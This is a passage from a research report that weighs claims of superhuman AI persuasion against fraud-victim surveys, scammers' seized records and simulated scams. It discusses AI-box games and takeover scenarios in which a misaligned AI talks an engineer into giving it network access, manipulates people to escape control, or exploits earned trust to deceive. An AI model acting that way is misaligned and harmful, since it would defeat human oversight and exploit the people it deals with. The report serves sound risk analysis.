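# Superhuman persuasion as an AI risk: what research on fraud victims shows

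## The claim about AI persuasion and why fraud can test it

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more reliably than the best human persuaders can. It matters to the study of AI risk because a computer program can't act physically on its own. In several scenarios, an AI system with its own aims gains power by persuading people to help it. For example, it gets an engineer to give it a network connection or an official to sign an order. The harder people are to persuade, the more such a system would have to rely on other methods, such as hacking.

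Fraud offers a way to find out how easy it is to persuade people to act against their own interest. A scammer is a hostile persuader, usually a stranger, and real money is at stake. Scammers have tried this on enough people that researchers can count the results. Fraud victimology is the empirical study of who loses money to fraud, how, and with what consequences. Whether its findings bear on AI depends on which claim about AI persuasion is meant, because there are at least three, and they differ greatly in strength.

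### Three versions of the claim

The oldest version of the claim is also the strongest. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought an advanced AI would be safe inside sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmer. He replied that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". This is a claim of near-certain control, since it means the system could win over any person, however determined they were to resist.

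To make the point, Yudkowsky played the role of the AI in typed conversations of at least two hours with people who said they could not imagine giving in. He staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second, won both, and refused to say how. Under the rules he wrote down afterwards, the AI player may lie freely but may not offer the other player, the gatekeeper, real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper may not leave before time is up or consult friends. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, quotes Yudkowsky on three later games for larger stakes, of which he won the first and lost the next two. He calls the results anecdotal. They suggest that people's confidence in their own resistance is a poor guide to it, but Yudkowsky lost two of the five games, so he did not demonstrate near-certain control, and nobody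 can examine what happened in the three he won.

A more general claim grew up around the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use it to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it prefers. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He does not state a law that ties manipulation to intelligence, and he describes an indirect route to social skill, in which a system good at AI research could build the social abilities it lacks.

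The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, criticizes Bostrom's book for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without such a gain in power. Bostrom compares a future machine and us to a man and a mouse, and Davis asks what follows if an elephant and a mouse are the better comparison. Davis was writing about power in general. We can call the same assumption about influence over people the scaling claim. It holds that manipulative power rises in proportion to intelligence, so a far more intelligent system would be far more manipulative.

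The weakest version of the claim is that AI will be somewhat more persuasive than the best humans. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, popularized it in a post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". This forecast fits badly with the scaling claim, in which persuasion rises with intelligence, though people sometimes cite Altman and Bostrom as if they agreed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover. The weakest version already has direct support in one setting, from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

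### The sceptics

Econlib quotes Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, as calling scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "just paranoid", because he thinks AI serves whoever makes it, much as domesticated animals do. On persuasion, Caplan has said that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not put together ten words that would make him kill himself. This is a reasonable objection to the claim of near-certain control, at least when the persuader has only a slogan. It has no force against the modest claim, and it is much weaker against a persuader who can send messages every day for weeks, as in romance-baiting, a scam that builds an online relationship and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

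The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower prediction that evidence could refute. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that few real tasks resemble chess, where human slowness is a severe handicap and machines far outperform people. In many other tasks, the outcome depends partly on chance that no amount of skill can remove, which they call irreducible error, and trained humans already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They apply this prediction especially to teams of trained humans using simple automated tools, a description that fairly describes an organised scam operation.

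The most important part of the claim is that it concerns persuading people to act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjects in tests of AI persuasion often have nothing to lose. In the evaluation they discuss, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could at worst forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity unprompted. Success in such tests shows little about whether a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their prediction is imprecise in one respect, because they do not know how much to allow for the limited patience of human persuaders. That allowance could be large for fraud, since some scams take weeks of conversation per victim and software does not get bored.

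The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, grants that irreducible error exists but questions why that should cap ability at exactly the human level. It argues that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted persuaders like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. It compares treating the best persuader yet observed as the limit to timing the fastest runner at 25 miles an hour and taking that for the speed of light. It also argues that there is no particular reason evolution on the savannah would have pushed human abilities to their theoretical maximum.

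This argument shows that the ceiling might be higher, but gives no reason to think it is much higher. The evolutionary part is also weaker for persuasion than for forecasting. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that success at persuading others has long affected reproduction, so evolution has probably selected for it much more strongly than for mathematical ability. Presumably evolution also selected for resistance to persuasion, since believing everything they heard would have harmed people. The commenter is unsure of the objection, and notes that language models already write good legal arguments and persuasive forum comments.

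*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction on persuasion is "already being falsified". It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged in an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The debates don't test the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The individual cases do involve terrible harm, but nobody knows how many people had similar conversations and did nothing, or what a human in the chatbot's place would have brought about. A proper test needs both acts that leave the person worse off and a count of those who refused.

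### What counts as persuasion

Part of this disagreement is about what "persuasion" means. *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the conclusion that the most effective way to persuade people is to blackmail or bribe them. If persuasion includes blackmail and bribery, it seems trivial that AI will become vastly superhuman at it, because AI can discover everyone's secrets, fears and desires. A reader who takes "persuasion" to mean talk alone will think the claim is about magic words and dismiss it, even if they agree with its proponents on all the facts.

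*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), gives definitions that separate most of the cases. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's choices, so it can succeed even when their reasoning is sound. This report also uses bribery in its ordinary sense of a real benefit in exchange for compliance.

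Fraud is mostly deception, though it often imitates bribery or coercion. A lottery scam offers a bribe that does not exist, and a caller who poses as the tax office threatens an arrest that he cannot make. This matters for AI because a system with no money and no police force can still use false promises and threats, provided people believe them. Fraud data show how often people do. They show much less about real blackmail or real payments, which are limited by what the persuader can deliver rather than by how well it talks.

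Another form of influence feels like none of these to the person being influenced. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the usual picture, a salesman working on a reluctant customer, is wrong for advanced AI. People will have excellent reasons to trust a system that is nearly always right, and the danger is that they won't notice the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is deception by the definitions above, but the persuader has first earned the trust honestly. Scammers rarely have an honest record to exploit. Some fake one by paying out small "profits" before the large theft, so fraud partly covers this case.

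Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, since it interferes with a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only when the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. Fraud statistics record outcomes, such as the money lost, but rarely what the scammer said to get it, so evidence about technique has to come from scammers' manuals, victims' accounts and experiments.

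### Why fraud is a test, and of what

The objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raise against laboratory work does not apply to fraud, where the target loses money, sometimes a life's savings, and the persuader intends that loss. Researchers cannot reproduce this. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to inflict real harm on participants, so they use small stakes as an indicator of larger ones. With fraud, the harm has already happened and researchers only have to count it. Fraud also involves a great many attempts, by persuaders of every level of ability on targets of every kind. Many of those targets hang up, and the chatbot cases lack such refusals.

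Fraud research can only study human scammers, from clumsy to gifted, so any conclusion about superhuman persuasion is extrapolation. If results improve steeply with skill across the human range, the scaling claim becomes more believable. If gifted scammers do little better than mediocre ones, the claim loses its most natural support, though it could still be true, because there might be a method of influence that no human is clever enough to find. Scammers also tend to approach many people and need only some of them to fall for it, whereas near-certain control concerns one chosen person. How much this difference matters depends on what an AI takeover would require.

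### From exposure to loss

Every scam has to get through the same sequence. Exposure means that a scam attempt reaches a person, whether or not the person responds. Engagement is any response to it, such as replying, calling back or clicking. Compliance is doing what the scammer asks, which may be paying, giving personal information or installing an app. The number of victims is then a product:

victims = people exposed × share who engage × share of those who comply

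Persuasive skill acts on the two shares. How many people engage depends largely on the lure, the message or pretext that opens the scam. How many of those comply depends most on the operator, who conducts the conversation for the scam organisation. Neither share can exceed 1, which is a problem for the scaling claim as people usually put it. If 5% of those who engage go on to comply, a persuader ten times as powerful might get 50% to comply, but one a hundred times as powerful can't get more than 100%.

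"In proportion" therefore has to refer to a quantity with no upper limit. One natural choice is the odds of compliance, the number of people who comply for each person who does not. If 5% comply, the odds are 1 to 19. If skill multiplies those odds by *k*, the share who comply becomes *k*/(*k* + 19), which approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The table applies this to an invented scam that reaches a million people, 2% of whom engage. The lure stays the same while the operator becomes more skilled.

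| Odds of compliance multiplied by | Share of engaged people who comply | Victims | Victims as share of people exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 34% | 6,897 | 0.69% |
| 100 | 84% | 16,807 | 1.68% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 19,627 | 1.96% |

A thousandfold improvement in the odds that someone who answers will pay gives a little under twenty times as many victims, because the other 980,000 people never enter the conversation. Twenty times the losses from fraud would still be a disaster, and a better lure could also raise the 2% who answer. If everyone answered and then paid, there would be a million victims. But if most people drop out before the conversation starts, the operator's skill matters less than one would guess from watching a brilliant operator at work.

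The two shares also affect each other. A more convincing lure draws in warier people who ignored the old one, and some of them back out later, so compliance among the engaged can fall even as the number of victims rises. A compliance rate therefore means little without the engagement rate. Yudkowsky's game is an extreme case because its rules oblige the gatekeeper to talk for two hours, which scammers can't require of their targets. This fixes exposure and engagement at 1, so only compliance can vary.

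If the scaling claim is right, the evidence we should expect to see differs by step. The claim implies nothing about exposure, which depends on phone lists, spam filters and the price of sending a message. AI can increase exposure by sending more messages, which would create more victims even if it were no more persuasive. A rise in total fraud losses after the arrival of AI is therefore weak evidence of superhuman persuasion.

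Throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers in a given time, is lowest at engagement. The scammer has only a line or two and often knows almost nothing about the reader. The scaling claim still implies that cleverer lures should do much better than ordinary ones, and should work on people who delete the ordinary kind. If response rates depend mainly on the pretext, or on whether the message matches something the reader was already expecting, greater intelligence would help the scammer less.

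Compliance gives the clearest test. If persuasion depends mainly on the persuader's skill, operators should differ greatly in how much money they bring in, and scam organisations should compete for the gifted ones and let them improvise. An organisation that can hire almost anyone, hand over a script and still make money is getting its results from the design of the scam. Susceptibility, a person's tendency to comply once exposed, should also matter less as the persuader improves. Under near-certain control it should not matter at all, and people would pay however lonely or careful they were. Interruptions, such as a warning from a bank clerk or a call from a daughter, should make little difference to someone dealing with a sufficiently able persuader, and researchers can check how much difference they make with the able persuaders who exist now.

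## Who is defrauded: victim surveys and scammers' own records

We can start testing these predictions by looking at how many people give in to human scammers, and whether those people differ from everyone else. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of the public, and some of the best comes from scammers' own customer databases.

### How many people lose money to fraud

*Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) pooled 12 studies of 41,711 older Americans. It included only studies that drew random samples from the general population and questioned older people directly. It counted fraud by strangers but not financial abuse by relatives and other trusted people. Over periods of up to five years, 5.6% of people reported being a victim (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 7.8%). The figure for a single year was 5.4%, or about one person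 in 18.

The two figures are oddly close, since a longer period should include more victims. People may forget frauds from several years back, or the studies that covered longer periods may have used less detailed questions. Detailed questions do seem to identify more victims. Studies that used a single general question about fraud found a prevalence of 3.6%, while those that asked about a series of specific scams found 7.1%. The studies surveyed different people, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but other surveys also suggest that it matters. When the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, asked 2,000 adults detailed questions about seven categories of fraud, half reported being a victim.

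*The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) tested whether presenting a survey as being about crime changes how many people report fraud. All 3,000 participants answered the same questions about 20 types of fraud, but some, chosen at random, first saw a title about crime and six questions about robbery, assault and similar offences. In this group, 24% reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 28% of those who saw a neutral introduction.

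That difference is small overall, but it varied widely by age. The crime framing lowered the estimated rate from 22% to 12% among people aged 65 and over, and from 42% to 29% among those aged 25 to 34. It made no difference for people between those age groups, whose rate was 26% either way. People aged 65 and over therefore appear to have less than half the risk of the middle-aged under the crime framing, but about 85% of it under the neutral one. Comparisons between groups can depend on the framing as much as the overall rate does.

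Researchers can also question people they already know to be victims. Beals cites studies in which up to 70% of known victims of certain frauds did not identify themselves as victims. *Senior Fraud Cases are Underreported, Says New AARP Study* (Senior Housing News, 2011) describes a survey that included 723 victims on law enforcement lists. Of these, 37% of those over 55 acknowledged that they had been victims, compared with 56% of those under 55. If older and younger people had the same risk of fraud, this difference would make the rate found by a survey about a third lower for older people.

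Surveys are a more reliable guide to changes in fraud than to its level, provided the question stays the same. The Health and Retirement Study, which has followed a national panel of older Americans since 1992, has asked in several waves whether people were victims of fraud in the past five years. Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues found that the share answering yes rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022 (*Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, 2026). They note that some respondents may have counted failed attempts. Even if none did, the rise could come entirely from people receiving more scams.

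### Few traits predict who pays

The Health and Retirement Study also records what people were like before the fraud. DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, used it to compare victims and non-victims among 11,461 respondents, 5% of whom reported a fraud. For traits that change over time, such as depression and cognition, they used answers from six years before the fraud questionnaire, so the answers could not be a result of the frauds.

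In the pooled data, victims were younger, better educated, more depressed and more often male, but the effects were small. Each extra year of age lowered the chance of reporting fraud by about 0.1 percentage points, and each extra year of education raised it by about 0.4. Men's chance was 0.9 points higher than women's, and each additional symptom on an eight-item depression scale added 0.3 points. None of these four traits was a significant predictor in all three waves, though the last wave had only 414 people. DeLiema and colleagues also tried to sort the victims into demographic types, but the four types in their best solution were poorly separated.

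They conclude that anyone may become a victim under the right circumstances. Whether someone does probably depends a lot on which scam reaches them and when. If a skilled persuader could win over anyone, traits would predict nothing, but nearly everyone whom scammers approached would also pay. Nine in ten Americans encounter a fraud attempt in a single year, according to a national survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, yet 95% of the Health and Retirement Study sample reported no fraud in five years.

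The single yes-or-no question also partly obscures who is defrauded, because it lumps together frauds whose victims have opposite traits. AARP compared known victims with the general population and found that investment-fraud victims were more likely to be male, married and college-educated, with incomes of $50,000 or more. Lottery-fraud victims were more likely to be single, without a college degree and on lower incomes. Much of the pattern cancels out when the two groups are combined.

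A special module in the 2016 wave of the Health and Retirement Study asked about these frauds separately. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* (2020) reports that, of 1,220 people, 5.0% had experienced investment fraud and 4.4% prize or lottery fraud. People with more savings and other non-housing wealth in 2010 were more likely to report investment fraud later. People with less housing wealth and more symptoms of depression were more likely to report prize fraud. Neither financial literacy nor low social integration significantly predicted either kind, but with only about 60 victims of each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

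#### Age

Most surveys find that older people are defrauded less often than younger adults. DeLiema and colleagues cite a Federal Trade Commission survey in which 14.3% of people aged 45 to 54 reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 7.3% of those aged 65 to 74 and 6.5% of those over 75. They also cite an online panel in which the average victim was 41 and the average non-victim 50. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a systematic review, identifies news reports as the source of many of the claims that older people are more often targets of online fraud.

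Part of this gap may exist because older victims are less likely to admit they were defrauded. We can correct for this by dividing each rate by the share of known victims who admit to it. This raises the rate from 7.3% to about 20% for people aged 65 to 74, and from 14.3% to about 26% for people aged 45 to 54. The older group's rate is still lower, but by about a quarter instead of a half. The correction is crude because the admission rates come from victims of particular frauds in a different survey.

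Complaints to the authorities show a similar pattern in who loses money, but not in how much they lose. DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*, analysed complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. Older people who complained were less likely to have lost money than people aged 30 and under, but those who did lost hundreds of dollars more on average. Complaints are a very selective source, however. In an AARP survey, only 14% of fraud victims had told the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission.

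#### Education, financial literacy and cognition

Several studies have found that victims of investment fraud understand money better than non-victims. In a 2006 study cited by DeLiema and colleagues, for example, victims scored higher on financial literacy questions. One likely reason is exposure, since people who know about shares and bonds are more likely to be looking for investments and have more to invest. AARP's comparison gives the exposure explanation some general support. Among people over 50, 65% of known victims had put themselves in two or more sales situations, such as a presentation with a free meal, compared with 52% of the general population.

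Financial literacy does seem to help against other frauds. For *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues gave a five-question financial quiz to people who had reported scams of many kinds. Those who refused to engage averaged 3.3 correct answers, those who engaged without losing money averaged 3.0, and those who lost money averaged 2.7. This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because investment fraud made up less than 2% of the sample.

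Studies disagree about whether people with weaker cognition are more likely to be defrauded. In the Health and Retirement Study, cognitive test scores did not predict who was later defrauded, but the fraud questionnaire went only to people who could answer for themselves, so those with severe impairment were missing. Laboratory tests have more often found weaker cognition to be a risk factor, though they measure susceptibility rather than actual losses.

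Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, did find a difference between actual victims and non-victims. They surveyed 151 people aged 60 to 90 in Ontario, 51 of whom had been victims. Victims rated their own language, memory and attention lower, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation overall. Judges and colleagues write that a ten-point drop on this scale, which runs from 24 to 120, makes a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim. Their own odds ratio of 0.93 per point gives a much smaller effect:

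0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

So a drop of ten points roughly doubles the odds. Even that may overstate the effect of cognition, because people rated themselves after the fraud, and being scammed may well have lowered their opinion of their own memory and attention.

#### Loneliness, depression and lack of money

The evidence linking loneliness to fraud victimization is stronger than for most traits. The best evidence is in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of households that US postal inspectors had identified by intercepting money mailed to scammers. Among 823 respondents aged 60 and over, each extra point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more frauds in the past year.

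Being around other people did not seem to protect against fraud. Those who lived with others reported as many frauds as those who lived alone, and neither seeing friends and family more often nor asking trusted people for financial advice made a significant difference. The feeling of loneliness seems to be what matters, and people can feel lonely even when they live with others. This would also explain why social integration did not predict fraud in the Health and Retirement Study module.

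Some evidence points the other way. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022) compared 99 non-victims with 56 people who had gone to the police in Kyoto after falling victim to special fraud, in which a caller or letter-writer typically poses as a relative or official. The victims were more likely to live alone and went out less, and 49 of the 56 were women, compared with 61 of the 99 non-victims. A person at home alone is more likely to answer the telephone, so part of the difference may again be due to greater exposure to scam attempts.

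Depression predicted fraud in the pooled Health and Retirement Study data and prize fraud in the module. The researchers measured depression years earlier, so the frauds they counted can't have caused it. In *Exposed to Scams*, 38% of people who lost money said they probably or certainly could not find $2,000 for an emergency, compared with 20% of the others. Among the known mail-fraud households, people who could not find $2,000 reported 30% more frauds. Fraud losses may partly explain both findings, because losing money to a scam makes it harder to find $2,000.

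#### Trust and personality

Judges and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between fraud victims and non-victims, either on a general question about whether people are trustworthy or in ratings of six groups, including strangers. A sample of this size would often miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. Being cheated also presumably makes people less trusting, which could hide a difference that existed before the fraud. The result is still evidence against the idea that victims are simply people who trust everyone.

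Victims in the same study scored lower on conscientiousness and on honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed. The honesty-humility difference was about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Neither trait independently predicted victimization once the analysis included cognition. A taste for gambling may matter more. Among the known mail-fraud households, people who had bought both lottery tickets and scratch cards in the past month reported 50% more frauds than people who had bought neither. People more willing to take financial risks also reported more frauds.

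All the traits and habits in that study together explained 23% of the variation in how often people fell victim. Leguizamon and colleagues tried to predict fraud using a six-item scale of how financially vulnerable people feel. Even among those with the highest scores in 2018, only 12.5% reported a fraud by 2022, compared with 1.9% of those with the lowest. Only 19 of the 304 people were victims, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

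In a 2024 FINRA panel discussion, *The Latest Research*, Marguerite DeLiema said that statistical models are poor at predicting who will be a victim, and that loneliness and financial fragility are the most consistent factors. She thinks that what is going on in a person's life at that moment is a huge part of why they are defrauded. For a study of gift card scams, she interviewed about 27 victims. One was a dentist who had glanced at a jury summons between patients and put it aside. Two weeks later he got a call, apparently from the local police, saying he had missed jury duty and owed a lot of money. He went straight to Walmart to buy gift cards.

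It is unclear whether the summons was part of the scam. If it was real, the caller needed no unusual talent, because anyone who makes enough calls will eventually reach someone who happens to be expecting trouble over jury duty.

### Where people drop out

*Exposed to Scams* is the most useful survey for separating engagement from compliance. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues invited more than 90,000 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, and 1,408 completed the survey. Among these respondents, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. So about 43% of those who engaged lost money.

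The rates varied widely by type of scam and by how the scam reached people. The table's last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. The final column shows how many times as large losses would be if everyone who engaged had paid.

| Scam type or channel | Reports | Engaged | Lost money | Share of engaged who lost money | Maximum rise in losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
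| Online purchase | 157 | 84% | 47% | 56% | 1.8 times |
| Tech support | 225 | 64% | 32% | 50% | 2.0 times |
| Employment | 106 | 81% | 25% | 31% | 3.2 times |
| Fake cheque or money order | 106 | 64% | 22% | 34% | 2.9 times |
| Sweepstakes, lottery or prize | 54 | 59% | 15% | 25% | 3.9 times |
| Debt collection | 112 | 38% | 12% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Phishing | 199 | 18% | 4% | 22% | 4.5 times |
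| Tax collection | 200 | 15% | 3% | 20% | 5.0 times |
| *Social media* | 70 | 91% | 53% | 58% | 1.7 times |
| *Website* | 123 | 81% | 50% | 62% | 1.6 times |
| *Email* | 340 | 42% | 13% | 31% | 3.2 times |
| *Post* | 58 | 40% | 12% | 30% | 3.3 times |
| *Telephone* | 553 | 39% | 11% | 28% | 3.5 times |

Online purchase scams took money from about 16 times as large a share of people as fake tax collection scams, which took money from only 3%. Most of the difference came from whether people engaged at all. People were 5.6 times as likely to engage with an online purchase scam, and those who engaged were 2.8 times as likely to lose money. Online purchase scams were the most successful type, yet they need very little persuasion. Typically, someone sees goods for sale, pays for them and never receives them. A fake tax collector has to do much more talking and threatens people with immediate arrest.

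The telephone figures can be used to estimate how much a better talker could gain. Of the people whom scammers telephoned, 39% engaged and 11% lost money. If a perfect persuader got everyone who engaged to pay, but no more people engaged, the share who lost money would rise from 11% to 39%, a factor of about 3.5. A larger increase would require reaching the 61% who hung up or otherwise refused to respond. If everyone engaged and paid, the factor would be about 9.

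These figures are much less certain than the arithmetic, because the sample included only people who had reported a scam. People who hang up on a scammer rarely report it, so the real engagement rate is surely lower than 39%. The sample also leaves out people who never realised they had been cheated. People can recognise a fake tax call and report it without having paid, but buyers often discover a fake shop only when the parcel doesn't come. This would exaggerate the difference between the two scams' loss rates, perhaps by a lot. Phishing has a low loss rate partly because phishers often want passwords rather than money.

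The factor of 3.5 is probably also too low, because people who lost money have more reason to report a scam and to answer a survey about it. The median loss in the survey was $600, compared with $152 among all reports to the Better Business Bureau in 2018, which suggests that people with large losses were more likely to take part. If people who lost money were three times as likely to end up in the sample as people who engaged and escaped, then for every 11 people who lost money, 84 would have engaged and escaped, not 28. Perfect persuasion would then raise losses by a factor of 8.6. We don't know the true ratio, so the ceiling could be anywhere between 3.5 and 8.6, or higher.

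The survey found little or no difference in engagement or losses by gender, ethnicity, education or employment. People who lost money were two to three years younger on average than people who did not engage. They were also lonelier, scoring 4.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 3 to 9, and less likely to be married. People who had nobody to discuss the offer with were more likely to lose money, as were people who had not heard of the scam before. When a bank clerk or other third party tried to stop the scam, 51% of the targets avoided losing money.

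DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues also asked people who had engaged with a scammer how the encounter had felt. Those who lost money agreed more strongly than those who didn't that the scammer seemed official, that they were under time pressure, and that they had a chance to get ahead financially. We would expect this if the scammer's performance mattered. But people answered after the event, and those who had paid had an obvious reason to remember the scammer as convincing.

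### The scammers' own records

Surveys depend on what victims remember and are willing to admit, but scammers have good reason to keep accurate records of who pays. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes the databases of four mail scams that operated between 1999 and 2018. Two sold fake sweepstakes and lottery prizes, and two sold fake psychic readings. The US Postal Inspection Service seized the databases, and researchers at RTI International, a research institute, matched the names across them. They found 1,383,755 victims who had made 11,870,085 payments.

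Most victims (62%) paid more than once, and the average was about nine payments. *Using Scammers’ Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance...* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) classifies people who responded more than 20 times as chronic victims. They made up 8.8% of victims and lost an average of $1,771 each. Their combined losses of more than $216 million accounted for 62% of the scammers' revenue. The other 91% of victims lost about $100 each.

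Individual payments stayed small. In the sweepstakes scams, people sent about $23 each time, however many times they had paid before. In the psychic scams, repeat victims sent $20 on average the first time and $32 the second, and the amount then levelled off. The scammers made their money by getting the same people to pay repeatedly, rather than by building up to one very large payment as in romance-baiting.

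The payments also came faster. On average, 201 days passed between a victim's first and second payments, but people who had already paid more than 20 times paid again about every 20 days. Victims may have become easier to persuade, but part of the difference arises because the two averages cover different people. The 201-day average includes everyone who paid at least twice, even those who paid only twice in ten years, while the 20-day average includes only the most frequent payers, some of whom may have paid quickly from the start.

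This matters for the question of skill because the victims were persuaded by mass mailings. The sender of a letter cannot notice that a reader is hesitating, answer an objection or change the story halfway through. Yet some people paid once and others dozens of times in response to similar letters. That variation must come from the recipients, or from how many letters each of them got, and not from an operator's skill in conversation. An organisation can evidently take hundreds of millions of dollars without any conversation, provided it can find the right people and keep writing to them.

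Writing talent may still matter. All four scams were successful enough to build large databases, and the researchers had no records from scams that failed because of poor letters. Measuring how much a well-written letter helps would require sending different letters to similar people and comparing the responses.

The survey of known mail-fraud households also provides evidence of repeat payment. The researchers' first list of intercepted envelopes had 16,903 usable addresses, but only 2,857 were distinct, so the average household had sent about six of the payments that inspectors caught over 17 months. When the survey asked about the past year, however, about 35% of respondents reported no fraud.

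Some of these people were surely unwilling to admit it, or still didn't know that they were sending money to criminals. But the figure doesn't measure only denial. The inspectors began collecting addresses in July 2021 and the survey took place in the second half of 2023, so some of the payments were more than a year old. The researchers also had no names, so the person who filled in the survey may not have been the one who paid.

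### Why surveys and records disagree about age

In most surveys, older people are victims less often than younger adults. In the mail-fraud records, however, victims were 61 on average when they first paid, and 32% were over 70. People in their 80s made up less than 15% of the victims but nearly 30% of the losses. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024) reports that victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, while those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. The National Institute of Justice says it found definitively that older victims suffered more mail fraud and lost more money.

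Both kinds of evidence can be right because they measure different things. A survey usually counts a person once, whether they paid $20 or lost their savings. The records count every payment, so a few older people who pay every month have a large effect. The type of scam matters too. The Federal Trade Commission's surveys found that older people were less likely to be victims of most frauds, with the exception of fake prize promotions. Two of the four mail scams were fake prize promotions, and all four relied on the post, which younger people use less. Older victims are also less likely to admit in a survey that they were defrauded, but the scammers recorded their payments either way.

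Age itself may have quite a small effect on how people respond to a scam. A 9% higher chance of paying again is modest, and people over 80 were less likely than those in their 50s to fall for more than one type of scam. In the analysis of known mail-fraud households, which included only people aged 60 and over, those in their 70s and 80s reported about as many frauds as those in their 60s. The records show that older people made up a large part of the mail scams' victims, but they can't show that an older person is more likely to pay than a younger one who receives the same letter, because nobody knows how many letters each of them received.

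The scammers recorded only people who paid, not everyone they wrote to, so their records can't show how many more people a better letter would have persuaded, just as they can't settle the question of age. If the 1.38 million victims came from 5 million recipients, then 28% paid at some point, and even a letter that persuaded everyone would have produced only 3.6 times as many victims. If they came from 50 million, fewer than 3% paid, and such a letter would have produced 36 times as many. Similarly, a chronic victim who paid 21 times may have believed nearly all of 25 letters or thrown away nearly all of 1,000. The scammers had every reason to write most often to people who had already paid, so some of what looks like extreme susceptibility is probably due to the number of letters these people received.

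## Simulated scams and laboratory tests

In a simulated scam, researchers send the scam themselves, so they know who received it and how many ignored it, which surveys and scammers' records don't show. They can also send different lures to similar people. The most informative studies test people who don't know they are being tested. Other studies show volunteers a fake letter or advertisement and ask what they would do, which is easier to arrange but only measures intentions.

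### A fake government agency

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, tested how older people would respond to a fake government agency. Starting in October 2021, the researchers contacted 644 people in and around Chicago as the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", which they had invented. The participants all belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University that tests their cognition every year. They were 86 years old on average and had an average of 16 years of education; 78% were women and 92% were White.

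Everyone got two letters a month apart, and the 223 people with an email address on file also got two emails. A live agent tried to phone each person twice. The story was always that there had been suspicious activity on the person's file, which affected their state pension and health insurance, and that the agency needed to check whether they had authorised it. The agent then asked for personal information, including the last four digits of their Social Security number, which American institutions often use to confirm identity.

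Yu and colleagues sorted people into three groups. The first group, which included most people, neither answered the phone nor called the number in the letter. The sceptical group spoke to the agent but questioned the call or refused to cooperate. The unsuspicious group spoke to the agent without scepticism, confirmed details about their account or gave the digits.

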